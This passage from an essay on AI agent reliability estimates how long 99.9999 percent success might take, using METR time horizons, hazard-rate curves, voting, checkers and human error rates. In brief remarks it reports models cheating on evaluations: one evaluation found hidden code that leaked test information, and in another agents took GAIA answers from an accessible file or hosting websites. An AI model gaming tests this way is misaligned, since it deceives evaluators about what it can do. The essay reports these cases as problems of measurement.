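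Despite this uncertainty, progress has been faster than Cotra expected. In January 2026 she predicted that the best horizon at the end of the year would be around 24 hours. By early March the estimate for Opus 4.6 was already half that, and she called her software engineering forecasts much too conservative.

Cheating makes the newest horizon values harder to interpret. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same software. In one case, the model's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the tests it was supposed to pass. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR treated the runs with cheating.

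METR extended its evaluations in November 2026. In the title of the update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote that AI R&D-relevant model capabilities "are improving rapidly" and "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some of the new tasks would take people far longer than the old ones, and some capabilities are still growing exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful.

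Horizons may be much shorter on everyday work than on METR's tasks. Ramez Naam argues this in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data from inside OpenAI and Google. He finds that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80 percent success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that OpenAI's agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. That suggests a 50 percent horizon of two or three hours on this work, compared with more than 16 hours on METR's tasks.

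### A constant risk of failure

To estimate a six-nines horizon from a 50 percent horizon, we need to know how the success rate falls as tasks get longer. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Toby Ord (2025), a researcher at the University of Oxford, proposes a simple answer based on the hazard rate, which is the chance of a fatal error in the next stretch of a task, given none so far. He assumes that an agent's hazard rate is constant throughout a task, with time measured by how long a person would need.

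If that rate is λ, the chance of getting through a task of length t is

S(t) = e^(−λt)

This is the rule for multiplying step probabilities, with very small steps. Setting S(t) to one half gives the 50 percent horizon, ln 2 / λ. Setting it to some other success rate p gives ln(1/p) / λ. Dividing one by the other removes λ:

horizon at p = 50 percent horizon × ln(1/p) / ln 2

| Success rate | Share of the 50 percent horizon | If the 50 percent horizon is 16 hours |
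|---|---|---|
| 80% | about 1/3 | 5.2 hours |
| 90% | about 1/7 | 2.4 hours |
| 99% | 1/69 | 14 minutes |
| 99.9% | 1/693 | 83 seconds |
| 99.9999% | 1.44 millionths | 0.08 seconds |

A radioactive atom behaves the same way. Its chance of decaying in the next minute doesn't depend on how long it has already lasted. The 50 percent horizon therefore works like a half-life, and doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50 percent chance of finishing a one-day task has a 25 percent chance of finishing a two-day task.

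Ord found that this curve fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own curve, with one adjustable number instead of two. It predicts that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80 percent horizon is 0.32 times its 50 percent horizon. The measured figure was 0.25, which is within the margin of error. If the curve is right, a natural explanation is that an agent has to complete many smaller tasks to finish a long one, and rarely recovers from a mistake.

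People don't seem to follow the same curve. METR's human testers succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. At a constant hazard, they would have succeeded on about 6 percent of 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded on more than 20 percent. People may be better than models at catching their own mistakes. But Ord points out that a mix of strong and weak testers would produce the same pattern even if each person had a constant hazard, because the strong testers would account for most of the successes on long tasks.

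### How long six nines would take

Suppose the 50 percent horizon is 16 hours and the target is 99.9999 percent success on one-hour tasks. Under the constant-hazard model, the 99.9999 percent horizon starts at 0.083 seconds. It has to grow to 3,600 seconds, a factor of about 43,000, which takes about 15.4 doublings.

| Doubling time | Years needed | Date, counting from May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 3.8 | early 2030 |
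| 4 months | 5.1 | mid-2031 |
| 7 months | 9.0 | mid-2035 |

METR added its first measurement in the 16-hour range in May 2026. If the true horizon on the relevant work is two hours, as OpenAI's research tasks suggest, reaching the target would take three more doublings than it would from 16 hours. The number of doublings also depends on the length of the tasks, and 99.9999% reliability on one-minute tasks would take only about 9.5, or a little over three years at four months each.

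The same calculation looks much less plausible when applied to long tasks. An agent that fails a one-hour task once in a million attempts has a half-life of about 693,000 hours, or nearly 350 years of one person's work at 2,000 hours a year. So reaching six nines this way assumes that the doubling continues until agents can finish centuries-long tasks half the time. Agents may become extremely reliable at short tasks long before that, but then the constant-hazard model is wrong and the dates in the table don't follow.

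The dates also assume that high-reliability horizons double as quickly as the 50 percent one. METR expects them to, because its trends at 50 and 80 percent have been very similar. Ord notes that the doubling times in the 2025 data were 212 and 213 days. But in the September 2026 figures from 80,000 Hours, the 80 percent horizon is less than one fifth of the 50 percent one, compared with one quarter for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A commenter on *METR Time Horizons* saw the 80 percent horizon rise rapidly up to OpenAI's o3 and then return to its earlier slope. These results could mean that high-reliability horizons are growing more slowly, or that noise has inflated the recent 50 percent figures.

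### A risk that changes as the task goes on

In February 2026 Ord gave up the constant hazard. An analysis by Gus Hamilton had fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, which engineers and doctors use to study how failure rates change with age:

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^k)

The parameter s sets the scale and k sets the shape. The hazard is constant if k is 1 and rises during the task if k is above 1. If k is below 1, the hazard falls, so an agent that has got through the first hour without failing is less likely to fail in the second than it was in the first. Hamilton's estimates of k were about 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people. The estimates for every AI model were below 1, which persuaded Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, that the hazard does decline.

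A falling hazard sounds like good news, and for very long tasks it is. For short tasks it is bad news, because the risk is concentrated at the start and a short task consists entirely of the start. The horizon at success rate p becomes

50 percent horizon × (ln(1/p) / ln 2)^(1/k)

If k is 0.6, the six-nines horizon of an agent with a 16-hour 50 percent horizon drops from 0.08 seconds to about 11 millionths of a second. Raising that horizon to one hour then takes about 28 doublings, which is 9.4 years at four months per doubling or 16.5 years at seven months. If k is 0.9, it takes about 17.6 doublings, or 5.9 years at four months each. A change in k that makes little difference to the middle of the curve can therefore add years to the forecast.

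We can learn little from such a curve about very short tasks. If people have a 50 percent horizon of an hour and a half and k is 0.37, the curve gives them a six-nines horizon of less than a trillionth of a second. No task is that short, so at that point the curve no longer describes anything people do.

The Weibull curve and METR's logistic curve fit the data about equally well, with METR's slightly ahead, but the Weibull's 99 percent horizon is only one twentieth as long. Ord leaned towards the Weibull because he found it more plausible in advance, but he called 99 percent horizons, which require only two nines of reliability, "deeply uncertain".

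### What a horizon curve cannot identify

Hamilton and Ord interpret the falling hazard to mean that an agent becomes less likely to fail, per unit of time, as it works through a task. Zhao proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (November 2026) that horizon curves can't support this interpretation, because they compare tasks of different lengths and don't follow a single task through time.

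Suppose half of all tasks have a half-life of 10 minutes for some agent and the other half have a half-life of 10 hours, with a constant hazard within every task. The agent succeeds on about 47 percent of one-hour tasks, and nearly all of those successes are on tasks with the 10-hour half-life. On two-hour tasks it succeeds about 44 percent of the time. If all tasks had the same constant hazard, that figure would have been 22 percent. Anyone looking at the combined results would therefore conclude that the hazard drops sharply after the first hour, even though it doesn't drop within any task.

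Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao showed that a suitable mixture of constant-hazard tasks can produce exactly any curve of METR's form with β at or below 1. Zhao then gave each task a Weibull hazard with shape k and let tasks differ in difficulty in any way, provided that the mix of difficulties was the same at every length. Under these assumptions, a curve with slope β is compatible with every k from β upwards. Better data of the same kind would not show whether the hazard within tasks falls, stays constant or rises, because all three can produce an identical curve.

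#### What repeated runs add

Under some assumptions, running the same task twice can show whether the hazard is constant, rising or falling. If it is constant, two attempts at a one-hour task carry the same total risk as one attempt at a two-hour task, so the chance that both short attempts succeed should equal the chance that the long one does. If the hazard rises during a task, the second hour is riskier than the first, so two short successes are more likely than one long one, and if it falls, they are less likely. In Zhao's model, the chance that two runs of length t both succeed is S(2^(1/k) × t).

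Zhao applied this test to METR's public records, which cover 170 tasks in the older release and 228 in the newer one. An estimate of 1/k above one would indicate a falling hazard. No model's 95 percent confidence interval was entirely above one. For all five leading models in the older release, the interval was entirely below one when runs from different batches were compared, which points to a rising hazard. GPT-5's estimate was 0.30, with an interval from 0.12 to 0.54.

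The newer release gives weaker support. Only five leading models had enough runs in different batches, and three of them had intervals below one. When Zhao used all pairs of runs but kept only the tasks that people had been timed on, none of the ten leading models had an interval below one. The test also assumes that repeated runs are independent once the task is fixed. Shared faults in the test equipment could break that assumption and make a hazard look as if it were rising. Zhao, the paper's only author, had AI assistants do much of the mathematical derivation and then checked it. The proof that a single curve is ambiguous is better supported than the estimates because it rests on established results in survival analysis.

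If the hazard does rise within tasks, agents may be building on their earlier mistakes, or a task's difficulty for an agent may grow faster than the time a person needs to do it. METR's data can't separate these explanations. Zhao suggests giving agents the same task cut off at several points and running each version repeatedly.

The shape greatly affects how long an agent can work at six-nines (99.9999%) reliability. If an agent has an even chance of lasting 16 hours on a task and k is 2, it would have six-nines reliability for the first 69 seconds, compared with 0.08 seconds at a constant hazard.

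#### Some tasks always fail

Repeated runs also show that much of an agent's unreliability is predictable. METR reports that GPT-5, whose horizon was then about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always solved about a third of tasks lasting 90 minutes to three hours, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. According to an analysis that Zhao cites, 83 percent of the sets of repeated runs across METR's data either all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60 percent expected if the runs were independent.

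The kind of task can matter more than its length. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks and 35 percent of four-to-eight-hour ones, well above the 21 percent or so that a constant hazard rate would predict for the longer tasks. The difference between kinds of task was larger. The agents succeeded on 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code to serve models to users.

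A company that gives agents only the jobs they always complete may get very high reliability well before the average curve reaches that level. But making agents more consistent at work they can already do would not help with tasks like the one-third that GPT-5 never completed.

### Tests that vary the length directly

Two studies from 2026 compare success on longer tasks with what simple multiplication would predict. In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) built 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, and gave them to ten open-weight models, which anyone can download. They ran each task three times with each of two kinds of scaffolding. The full study had 23,392 runs.

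With the simpler scaffolding, average success was 76 percent on tasks that would take a person up to five minutes, 60 percent on tasks of five to 30 minutes, 51 percent on tasks of 30 minutes to two hours, and 52 percent on longer tasks. Khanal and colleagues argue that success fell faster than geometric decay, the steady decline that independent errors would produce. Mistral Nemo, for example, completed 53.5 percent of the shortest tasks. If tasks in the next group were twice as long, geometric decay would give a success rate of 0.535², or about 29 percent, but the model completed 12 percent.

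Six of the ten models fell below the prediction in this way. The result is weaker for longer tasks. Khanal and colleagues treat tasks of 30 minutes to two hours as four times as long as the shortest tasks, and on that basis only two of the ten models did worse than predicted. The assumed length ratios also look too small, given that the shortest tasks take at most five minutes. Larger ratios would lower the predictions, so more models would exceed them. The study is therefore good evidence that success can drop abruptly when tasks get a little longer, but it doesn't establish that success keeps falling faster than the geometric rule predicts.

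It also shows that human time is a poor measure of difficulty for some work. With partial credit, the models' scores fell from 0.90 on the shortest software tasks to 0.44 on the longest, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 on document processing. Some documents that take a person 45 to 60 minutes need only four to eight actions from an agent. Giving the agents a scratchpad for notes never improved their long-task scores and lowered them for six of the ten models.

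In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) controlled the number of steps exactly. In one experiment, an agent had to follow a hidden chain by inspecting each link to find the next. Qwen2.5-72B always succeeded with two or four links, but it succeeded 87 percent of the time with eight and 13 percent with 16. If the risk of failure were the same at every link, the eight-link result would imply about 76 percent success with 16.

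Across nine models and four kinds of artificial task, the geometric rule still fitted better than the alternatives in 28 of 36 combinations. But Mittal found that average accuracy per step fell from 58 percent in the first third of long runs to 44 percent in the last third, and interprets this as a rising hazard. Part of the fall must have another cause, because an agent that has already gone wrong will get later steps wrong too, and the hazard rate covers only runs that are still on track. Most of the models in both studies are much weaker than the best models of late 2026, so we can infer little about current systems from the size of these drops.

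### Why the curves can't be trusted at six nines

The competing curves in the following table all pass through the same point, a 50 percent horizon of 16 hours. METR's curve appears twice, with slopes that Zhao estimated for two models. The last column assumes that the horizon doubles every four months.

| Curve | 99 percent horizon | Six-nines horizon | Years to six nines on one-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
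| METR's, with GPT-5's slope in the older release | 15 minutes | 0.2 seconds | 4.7 |
| Constant hazard | 14 minutes | 0.08 seconds | 5.1 |
| Weibull, k = 0.9 | 9 minutes | 0.02 seconds | 5.9 |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 50 seconds | 11 millionths of a second | 9.4 |
| METR's, with Claude Opus 4.6's slope | 30 seconds | 7 millionths of a second | 9.6 |

The six-nines horizons differ by a factor of about 30,000. Even with the same formula and the same model, the horizon can change greatly when the set of tasks changes. With Zhao's estimates for GPT-5, METR's curve gives a six-nines horizon of 0.03 seconds on the older set of tasks and 0.0004 seconds on the newer one. The six-nines horizon thus fell by a factor of about 70, while the 50 percent horizon doubled from 121 to 241 minutes.

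All of these curves also approach 100 percent success as tasks get shorter, because of how their formulas work. But real systems may have some failures that don't depend on task length, such as a misread instruction or a tool that stops responding. If one task in 10,000 fails for reasons like these, reliability can't rise above 99.99 percent, however long the time horizon gets, until someone finds and removes the causes.

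METR doesn't report even a 99 percent horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, and they would have to be very short, which makes it hard to design them and to time people doing them. Faulty tasks would also matter much more. In a set of 228 equally weighted tasks, a single task that no agent could pass would limit the measured success rate to 99.6 percent.

The number of runs needed is an even bigger obstacle to confirming six nines (99.9999 percent reliability). To be 95 percent confident that an agent fails less than once in a million attempts, a tester would need about three million independent runs without a failure. METR makes about 1,000 runs per model.

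## How fast reliability has risen, and what raises it

A time horizon combines results from many different tasks. To learn whether a model does the same job correctly every time, researchers have to give it that job repeatedly. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) did this with 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They concluded that large gains in accuracy over those two years brought only small gains in reliability.

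They define accuracy as the share of attempts that succeed. Their reliability score excludes accuracy and averages three other properties: consistency between runs, robustness to changed conditions, and predictability, which is how well an agent's stated confidence matches its results. They report safety separately because an average would hide rare but disastrous failures.

### Two years of models on the same tasks

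Rabanser and colleagues took their tasks from two benchmarks. The part of GAIA they used has 165 questions that require an agent to browse the web, read files and reason in several steps. The other benchmark, τ-bench, simulates an airline's customer service. The agent talks to a simulated customer, looks things up and changes bookings, and it passes if the airline's database ends up in the right state. They used only the 26 airline tasks that have no known errors.

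According to the paper, the researchers ran each task five times. Where a model allowed it, they turned off the deliberate randomness in its answers, so any remaining differences came from causes such as rounding in parallel calculations. They then made the conditions worse by having GPT-4o rewrite each instruction in five ways, with typos and abbreviations. They also introduced faults such as timeouts into about a fifth of tool calls and changed the format of dates and field names. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100, and GPT-4o checked the records for broken rules, such as a refund of the wrong amount.

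These tests produce twelve metrics. The one closest to the six-nines forecast is outcome consistency. If an agent succeeds on a share p of its runs of a task, its score for that task is

(2p − 1)²

The score is 1 if the runs all succeed or all fail, and 0 if they split evenly. The table gives the airline scores from Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* for Claude 3 Haiku (the oldest model in the study), GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5.

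| | Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that succeeded | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Calibration | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Discrimination | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Robustness to rewording | 1.00 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Compliance with rules | 0.36 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

Calibration is one minus the average gap between an agent's confidence and its success rate. That gap shrank from 67 percentage points to 11. Discrimination is the chance that an agent was more confident about a randomly chosen success than about a randomly chosen failure. Guessing would score 0.5, and Claude 3 Haiku scored lower, which means it tended to be more confident about its failures than its successes. Compliance, the share of tasks in which the agent broke no rules, also improved greatly.

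Consistency rose much less. The tracker's overall consistency score also counts whether an agent takes similar actions and uses similar amounts of computation each time. Averaged over both benchmarks, this score is 0.72 for both Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-5.5, although GPT-5.5 succeeded more than four times as often.

But a model that always fails is perfectly consistent, so consistency scores can make progress look smaller than it is. The tracker's airline figures fit three runs per task, although the paper describes five. Assuming three runs, Claude 3 Haiku had mixed results on 7 of the 26 tasks and failed 16 to 18 of them every time. GPT-5.5 had mixed results on 5 and solved 18 or 19 every time. An airline would consider it a very large improvement to go from failing most tasks every time to solving most of them every time. The change from seven mixed tasks to five is also too small to show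 whether consistency improved.

Progress was weaker on GAIA. Princeton's page for GPT-5.5 lists 62.8 percent accuracy on GAIA and a consistency score of 0.61, compared with a consistency score of 0.84 on the airline tasks. By Princeton's definition of reliability, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than the models they replaced. Discrimination on GAIA hardly improved and got worse in some of the newest models. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that the airline tasks are easier to do consistently because they allow only a few valid actions, while an agent on the open web can go wrong in many more ways. For example, a reworded question might lead it to run an entirely different search.

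They also found that small models were often as consistent as large ones. They think this is because a larger model has more ways to solve a problem and so varies more from run to run. If they are right, consistency won't automatically improve as models grow.

The study used one kind of scaffolding for each benchmark, and other software might have made the agents steadier. It also covers no model released after May 2026. Still, its results cast some doubt on the forecast's starting point. GPT-5.5 had not reached one nine on either benchmark, and people typically answer GAIA's questions correctly more than 90 percent of the time.

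### Would enough capability make reliability redundant?

Rabanser and colleagues discuss the objection that the reliability they measure will improve without separate work. A model that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent, and it can safely express complete confidence, so perhaps developers should just make models more capable.

Rabanser and colleagues reply that this is true only at perfect accuracy, and current models are far from it. Until then, it matters whether a model's failures are predictable. If it always fails the same tasks, users can do those tasks themselves, but if it fails at random, they have to check everything. They expect models to keep falling short of perfect accuracy, because researchers design harder benchmarks as models improve.

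That last point is weaker than the rest. An airline's refunds don't get harder to process when benchmarks get harder, and the success rate on a fixed job may keep rising. As it rises, there is less room for inconsistency. Two runs of a task could disagree up to 18 percent of the time at 90 percent success, but at most about twice in a million at 99.9999 percent. The objection is therefore correct about the end of the process, but it doesn't explain how models get through the long stretch between 90 and 99.9999 percent, when it matters a great deal whether anyone can tell which attempts have failed.

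### The march of nines

Andrej Karpathy's rule for that stretch is that every nine of reliability takes the same amount of work. In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he called this a "march of nines". Demonstrations don't impress him, because a product has to handle all the odd situations that the demonstration avoided, which engineers have to deal with one by one.

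His example is the self-driving car, and its history fits the description. In 2012 Google co-founder Sergey Brin said ordinary people would be able to use self-driving cars within five years. In 2019 Elon Musk said Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Both predictions were wrong. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, opened driverless rides to the public in part of Phoenix in 2020. Karpathy still considered self-driving far from finished in 2025, partly because Waymo had so few cars.

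But driverless cars did eventually become highly reliable. Waymo's researchers compared 56.7 million miles of driving without a human at the wheel, up to January 2025, with human driving in the same cities. They reported that the driverless cars had about 85 percent fewer crashes that caused serious injury. Waymo made the comparison itself and chose where its cars operated, and the cars can ask remote staff for advice. The comparison is still much better evidence than a demonstration, because it includes rare failures over a long distance.

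People who expect rapid progress can point out that the early forecasts were right about the result, even though they got the date wrong. *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, a response by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, makes a similar argument about AI in general. He accepts that such obstacles cause delays, but thinks the outcome will be the same and that ten years is not much time.

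The cause of the extra nines is less clear. Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, told the investment firm a16z that today's AI and the AI of 2007 to 2009 have "nothing in common", and that the sensors and computers have changed too. Over almost 18 years, then, engineers replaced much of the system as well as refining it. The history of self-driving could therefore support a forecast that steady work will bring the later nines, or one in which they have to wait for new methods.

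#### Constant work and growing effort

If the work per nine is constant, the time per nine is constant only as long as the effort stays the same. Karpathy spent about five years at Tesla, and by his estimate it gained two or three nines in that time, so suppose that one nine takes two years at today's level of effort. Going from one nine to six then takes ten years of today's effort. If effort grows by a factor G each year, the number of years T needed to do W years' worth of today's work satisfies

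(G^T − 1) / ln G = W

The table gives the answer for different rates of growth. The last two columns drop Karpathy's rule and assume that each nine is harder to reach than the one before.

| Yearly growth in effort | Every nine takes the same work | Each takes twice as much as the last | Each takes ten times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 years | 62 years | 22,000 years |
| 50 percent | 4.0 years | 8.0 years | 22 years |
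| Doubling | 3.0 years | 5.5 years | 14 years |
| Fourfold | 1.9 years | 3.2 years | 7.5 years |

Todd's figures for computing power suggest roughly the fourfold row for recent years and the 50 percent row if chip production becomes the limit. Under Karpathy's rule, six nines could therefore be two years away or ten. The rule is compatible with very short timelines if the industry keeps expanding quickly, even though it sounds like an argument for long ones.

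The last column is worth taking seriously because engineers usually have to see a failure before they can fix it, and when failures become ten times rarer, they need about ten times as many trials to see one. But one fix can remove many failures, and an improved model sometimes removes whole categories of them. Nobody has measured the work per nine for language models, so we can't say which column is closest to the truth.

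The table's figures also depend on computing power being able to do the work that raises reliability. Some of that work, such as generating test cases, probably does grow with computing power, but finding out what an airline's customers really wanted takes customers and time.

### Retrying with a checker

Developers don't always need a better model to get better results. The simplest method is to check each answer and try again if it fails the check. Suppose a model is right with probability p on every attempt, and the checker accepts every right answer but also lets through a share b of the wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that are wrong is

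(1 − p)b / (p + (1 − p)b)

If the model is right 90 percent of the time and the checker accepts 1 in 100 wrong answers, about 0.11 percent of the accepted answers are wrong. That raises reliability from one nine to nearly three. Each accepted answer takes only about 1.1 attempts on average.

Getting to six nines this way requires a checker that misses no more than about one wrong answer in 110,000. The checker supplies five of the six nines, so the method works only where checking an answer is far more reliable than producing one. Running a program on test cases sometimes comes close to this, but having a second language model read through a business plan does not.

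Retries can even do harm when a task is beyond the model. If every attempt is wrong and the checker accepts one wrong answer in 100, there is a 63 percent chance that it will accept at least one wrong answer in 100 attempts. A sensible system stops after a few rejections and hands the task to a person.

Agents could be useful long before they are reliable at everything if they handed over the difficult cases. The discrimination scores matter because an agent has to recognize which cases those are. Rabanser and colleagues tested whether models would do better on the airline tasks if they skipped the ones to which they gave the lowest confidence ratings. For most models, the ratings were no more useful than random numbers, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 showed a modest benefit.

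### Voting

If there is no checker, several copies of a model can answer the same question and the system can take the majority answer. Suppose each copy is right 90 percent of the time, independently of the others. A majority of three is wrong 2.8 percent of the time, and a majority of 11 about 0.03 percent. With 23 copies, at least 12 have to be wrong for the majority to fail, and the chance of that is

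Σ C(23, j) × 0.1^j × 0.9^(23 − j), for j from 12 to 23

which is about 0.47 in a million. Twenty-one copies are not quite enough. So 23 cheap, mediocre answers appear to be worth one answer with six nines.

The calculation fails if the copies make the same mistakes. Suppose they all fail on 1 percent of tasks, perhaps because every copy misreads a misleading phrase in the same way. No number of votes will then get reliability above 99 percent. Voting can reach six nines only if shared failures occur on fewer than one task in a million, so developers still have to remove almost all of them.

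Shared failures are common. GPT-5.5 failed the same two or three of the 26 airline tasks in every run that the tracker appears to count. More copies would probably have failed them too, which alone would limit a majority vote to about 90 percent. Using different models helps less than one might hope. Rabanser and colleagues warn that language models often share training data and so tend to fail in the same places.

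Voting also makes results worse on any task that a model usually gets wrong. If each copy has a 40 percent chance of being right and the wrong copies all agree, a majority vote among 23 copies is right only about 16 percent of the time. Votes can be counted only when copies can give the same answer, as they can with a number but not with a legal brief.

### A million steps without an error

Voting works much better when the questions are very small. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), by Meyerson and colleagues, applies it to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2^20 − 1, or 1,048,575, moves. A model that made each move correctly 99.9 percent of the time would have practically no chance of finishing.

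Their system, MAKER, gives every move to a fresh call of a language model, which sees only what it needs for that move. It asks for the same move repeatedly until one answer is k votes ahead of the others. If each call is right with probability p, and all the wrong calls agree with one another, the chance of choosing the wrong move is

1 / (1 + (p / (1 − p))^k)

Suppose p is 0.99. With a lead of three votes, about one move in a million goes wrong, and the whole puzzle comes out right 34 percent of the time. With a lead of four, about one move in 96 million goes wrong, and the puzzle comes out right 99 percent of the time. Raising the lead from three to four adds nearly two nines of reliability per move and takes only about a third more model calls. Each nine takes about the same amount of work, as in Karpathy's march of nines, but here that work is about half a model call per move instead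 of years of engineering.

MAKER used a lead of three and solved the puzzle without error. As the theory predicts, the number of undecided moves fell exponentially after the first three rounds, so those rounds accounted for nearly all of the cost. A simpler rule, which accepts the first answer to get three votes, also produced a perfect solution.

A few moves took many more rounds of voting than the rest, which suggests that the errors were not fully independent and that some positions were consistently hard for the model. Meyerson and colleagues reduce this problem by "red-flagging", which means discarding answers that show signs of error, such as excessive length or the wrong format, before they count as votes.

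The Towers of Hanoi suits this method unusually well. The puzzle splits naturally into moves, and the system can describe the whole situation in a few lines. Exactly one move is correct at each point, so the votes are easy to compare. The prompt also contained the rule for choosing that move, so the model had to follow a known procedure a million times without ever having to find one. A short conventional program can solve the puzzle perfectly.

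Most work has no such recipe. A lawyer preparing a case has to decide what the steps are, and a fact in the last document may change the meaning of the first. If the plan is wrong, a system like MAKER will still follow it exactly. The experiment is good evidence that long tasks don't have to fail just because they are long. It doesn't show how much office work can be divided into pieces that small, or who would divide it.

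### Formal proof

In a few fields the checker can be almost perfect. A proof assistant such as Lean is a program that tests every line of a mathematical proof against fixed logical rules. A language model can submit hundreds of bad proofs without harm as long as the proof assistant rejects them. Engineers can use the same technique to prove that software meets its specification.

The specification is then the weak point. A proof shows only that the program matches what someone wrote down, and people often leave out things they care about. For many tasks they can't write a specification, because nobody has a formal definition of, for example, a sensible hotel or a fair employment contract.

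Partial guarantees are more realistic. Rabanser and colleagues suggest surrounding an agent with small components that engineers can verify, such as one that stops it from deleting files outside its working folder. The agent might still write a bad report, but it couldn't delete those files as long as the component works. Since the worst failures matter most, a few components like this may be worth more to a company than another nine of average reliability.

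### Counting very rare failures

Developers also need to test whether they have raised reliability. A system with a failure rate of 3/n gets through n independent attempts without a failure only about 5 percent of the time. So n attempts without a failure show, with 95 percent confidence, that the failure rate is below 3/n. Confirming six nines therefore takes three million attempts if none fail, or about 4.7 million if one does.

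By this rule, MAKER's million correct moves show that the voting system's failure rate was below about three in a million. Agent benchmarks support only much weaker claims. Running each of the 26 airline tasks five times gives 130 attempts. Passing all of them would show only that an agent's failure rate was below about 2.3 percent, and the real bound would be higher because repeated runs of one task are not independent. Passing five runs of each of the 165 GAIA questions would lower the bound to about 0.4 percent.

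Three million trials at a dollar each would cost $3 million, which a large company could afford. But the trials have to be repeated for each new version of the model, and perhaps after a change to its instructions or tools. Users give popular products millions of real tasks, and developers could learn a lot from these if they could tell which ones had failed. But a wrong clause in a contract, unlike a car crash, may go unnoticed for years.

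Errors in the tests can also hide high reliability. According to Princeton's page on the original airline benchmark, 24 of the 50 tasks have known problems, including wrong answer keys, contradictory policies and ambiguous descriptions. GPT-5.2, at its highest reasoning setting, scored 51.6 percent on all 50 tasks and 67.7 percent on the 26 sound ones, which implies about 34 percent on the faulty ones. An agent that did every job perfectly would also have lost marks, so its score could not have shown that it had reached two nines, let alone six. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found the same kind of fault.

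Other errors make agents look too good. The Princeton team found that agents could reach GAIA's answers through a file in a folder they could access, and that some went straight to websites hosting them. The team blocked these routes before producing the final results. It also found, however, that a missing software component had made agents fail every task with a particular kind of spreadsheet. To confirm six nines, a test must have fewer than one such mistake per million tasks, and hardly any human-made test meets that standard.

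### How reliable people are, and which jobs need six nines

Skilled people rarely reach six nines on a whole task. The Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique, a method from the 1980s widely used to assess nuclear plants and railways, gives a typical failure rate for each kind of task. People fail about 16 percent of the time at a complex task that needs a high level of understanding and skill, and 2 percent of the time at a quick, well-practised routine. Even a motivated expert with time to correct mistakes fails at a completely familiar task about once in 2,500 attempts. These rates are rough starting values that assessors adjust to the circumstances.

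On these figures, the reliability of skilled work ranges from slightly under 90 percent to a little over 99.9 percent. Human-level AI therefore doesn't need 99.9999 percent reliability on most tasks, and a system that achieved it across nearly all cognitive work would be far more dependable than any person.

People reach nearly six nines of reliability if the unit is small enough. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year and have about six million police-reported crashes, or one in roughly 530,000 miles. That is 99.9998 percent reliability per mile, and many minor mistakes cause no crash because the driver or somebody else corrects them. Organisations add further nines by having people check one another's work. A fair comparison would therefore be between an AI system with its checkers and an office with its reviewers.

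How much reliability a job needs depends mainly on how much harm a failure does. If a success gains v and a failure loses L, letting a system work unchecked produces a net gain on average when its failure rate is below v / (v + L).

| Value of a success | Cost of a failure | Reliability needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| $2 | $20 | 91% |
| $5 | $5,000 | 99.9% |
| $10 | $10 million | 99.9999% |

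A drafted email might belong in the first row and a payment to a supplier in the second. The third row, where a failure does a million times as much harm as a success does good, contains few office jobs but includes work that could kill people, such as setting the dose on a radiotherapy machine. Scale can matter too, because a service with a billion requests a day will still fail 1,000 times a day at six nines.

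How reliable an agent needs to be depends heavily on whether someone reviews its work. Rabanser and colleagues point out that coding assistants became popular despite frequent mistakes because a programmer reads the code before using it. They argue that an agent that fails unpredictably on one task in ten can be a useful assistant but shouldn't work alone.

Some industries already demand more than six nines. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US aviation regulator's target of no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Aircraft makers meet it by installing several independent systems, so that one can take over if another fails, and by working hard to prevent any single fault from disabling them all.

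## Which breakthroughs are said to be missing

Retries, voting and checkers make a model more reliable at tasks it can already do, but they can't give it new abilities. The argument that human-level AI is near therefore also assumes that the missing abilities will be developed soon. How plausible this is depends on what each ability requires.

Developers might close a gap between today's language models and human-level AI by training larger models on more data. They might have to combine known techniques that the leading models don't yet use. Or they might need a breakthrough, a new method that removes a limit which more computing power and data would leave in place. A company can buy computing power and assign engineers to combine known techniques, but it can't plan when someone will think of a new method. Sarma and colleagues call the choice between scaling and new approaches "arguably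 the central disagreement in AGI forecasting".

### Aguirre's table

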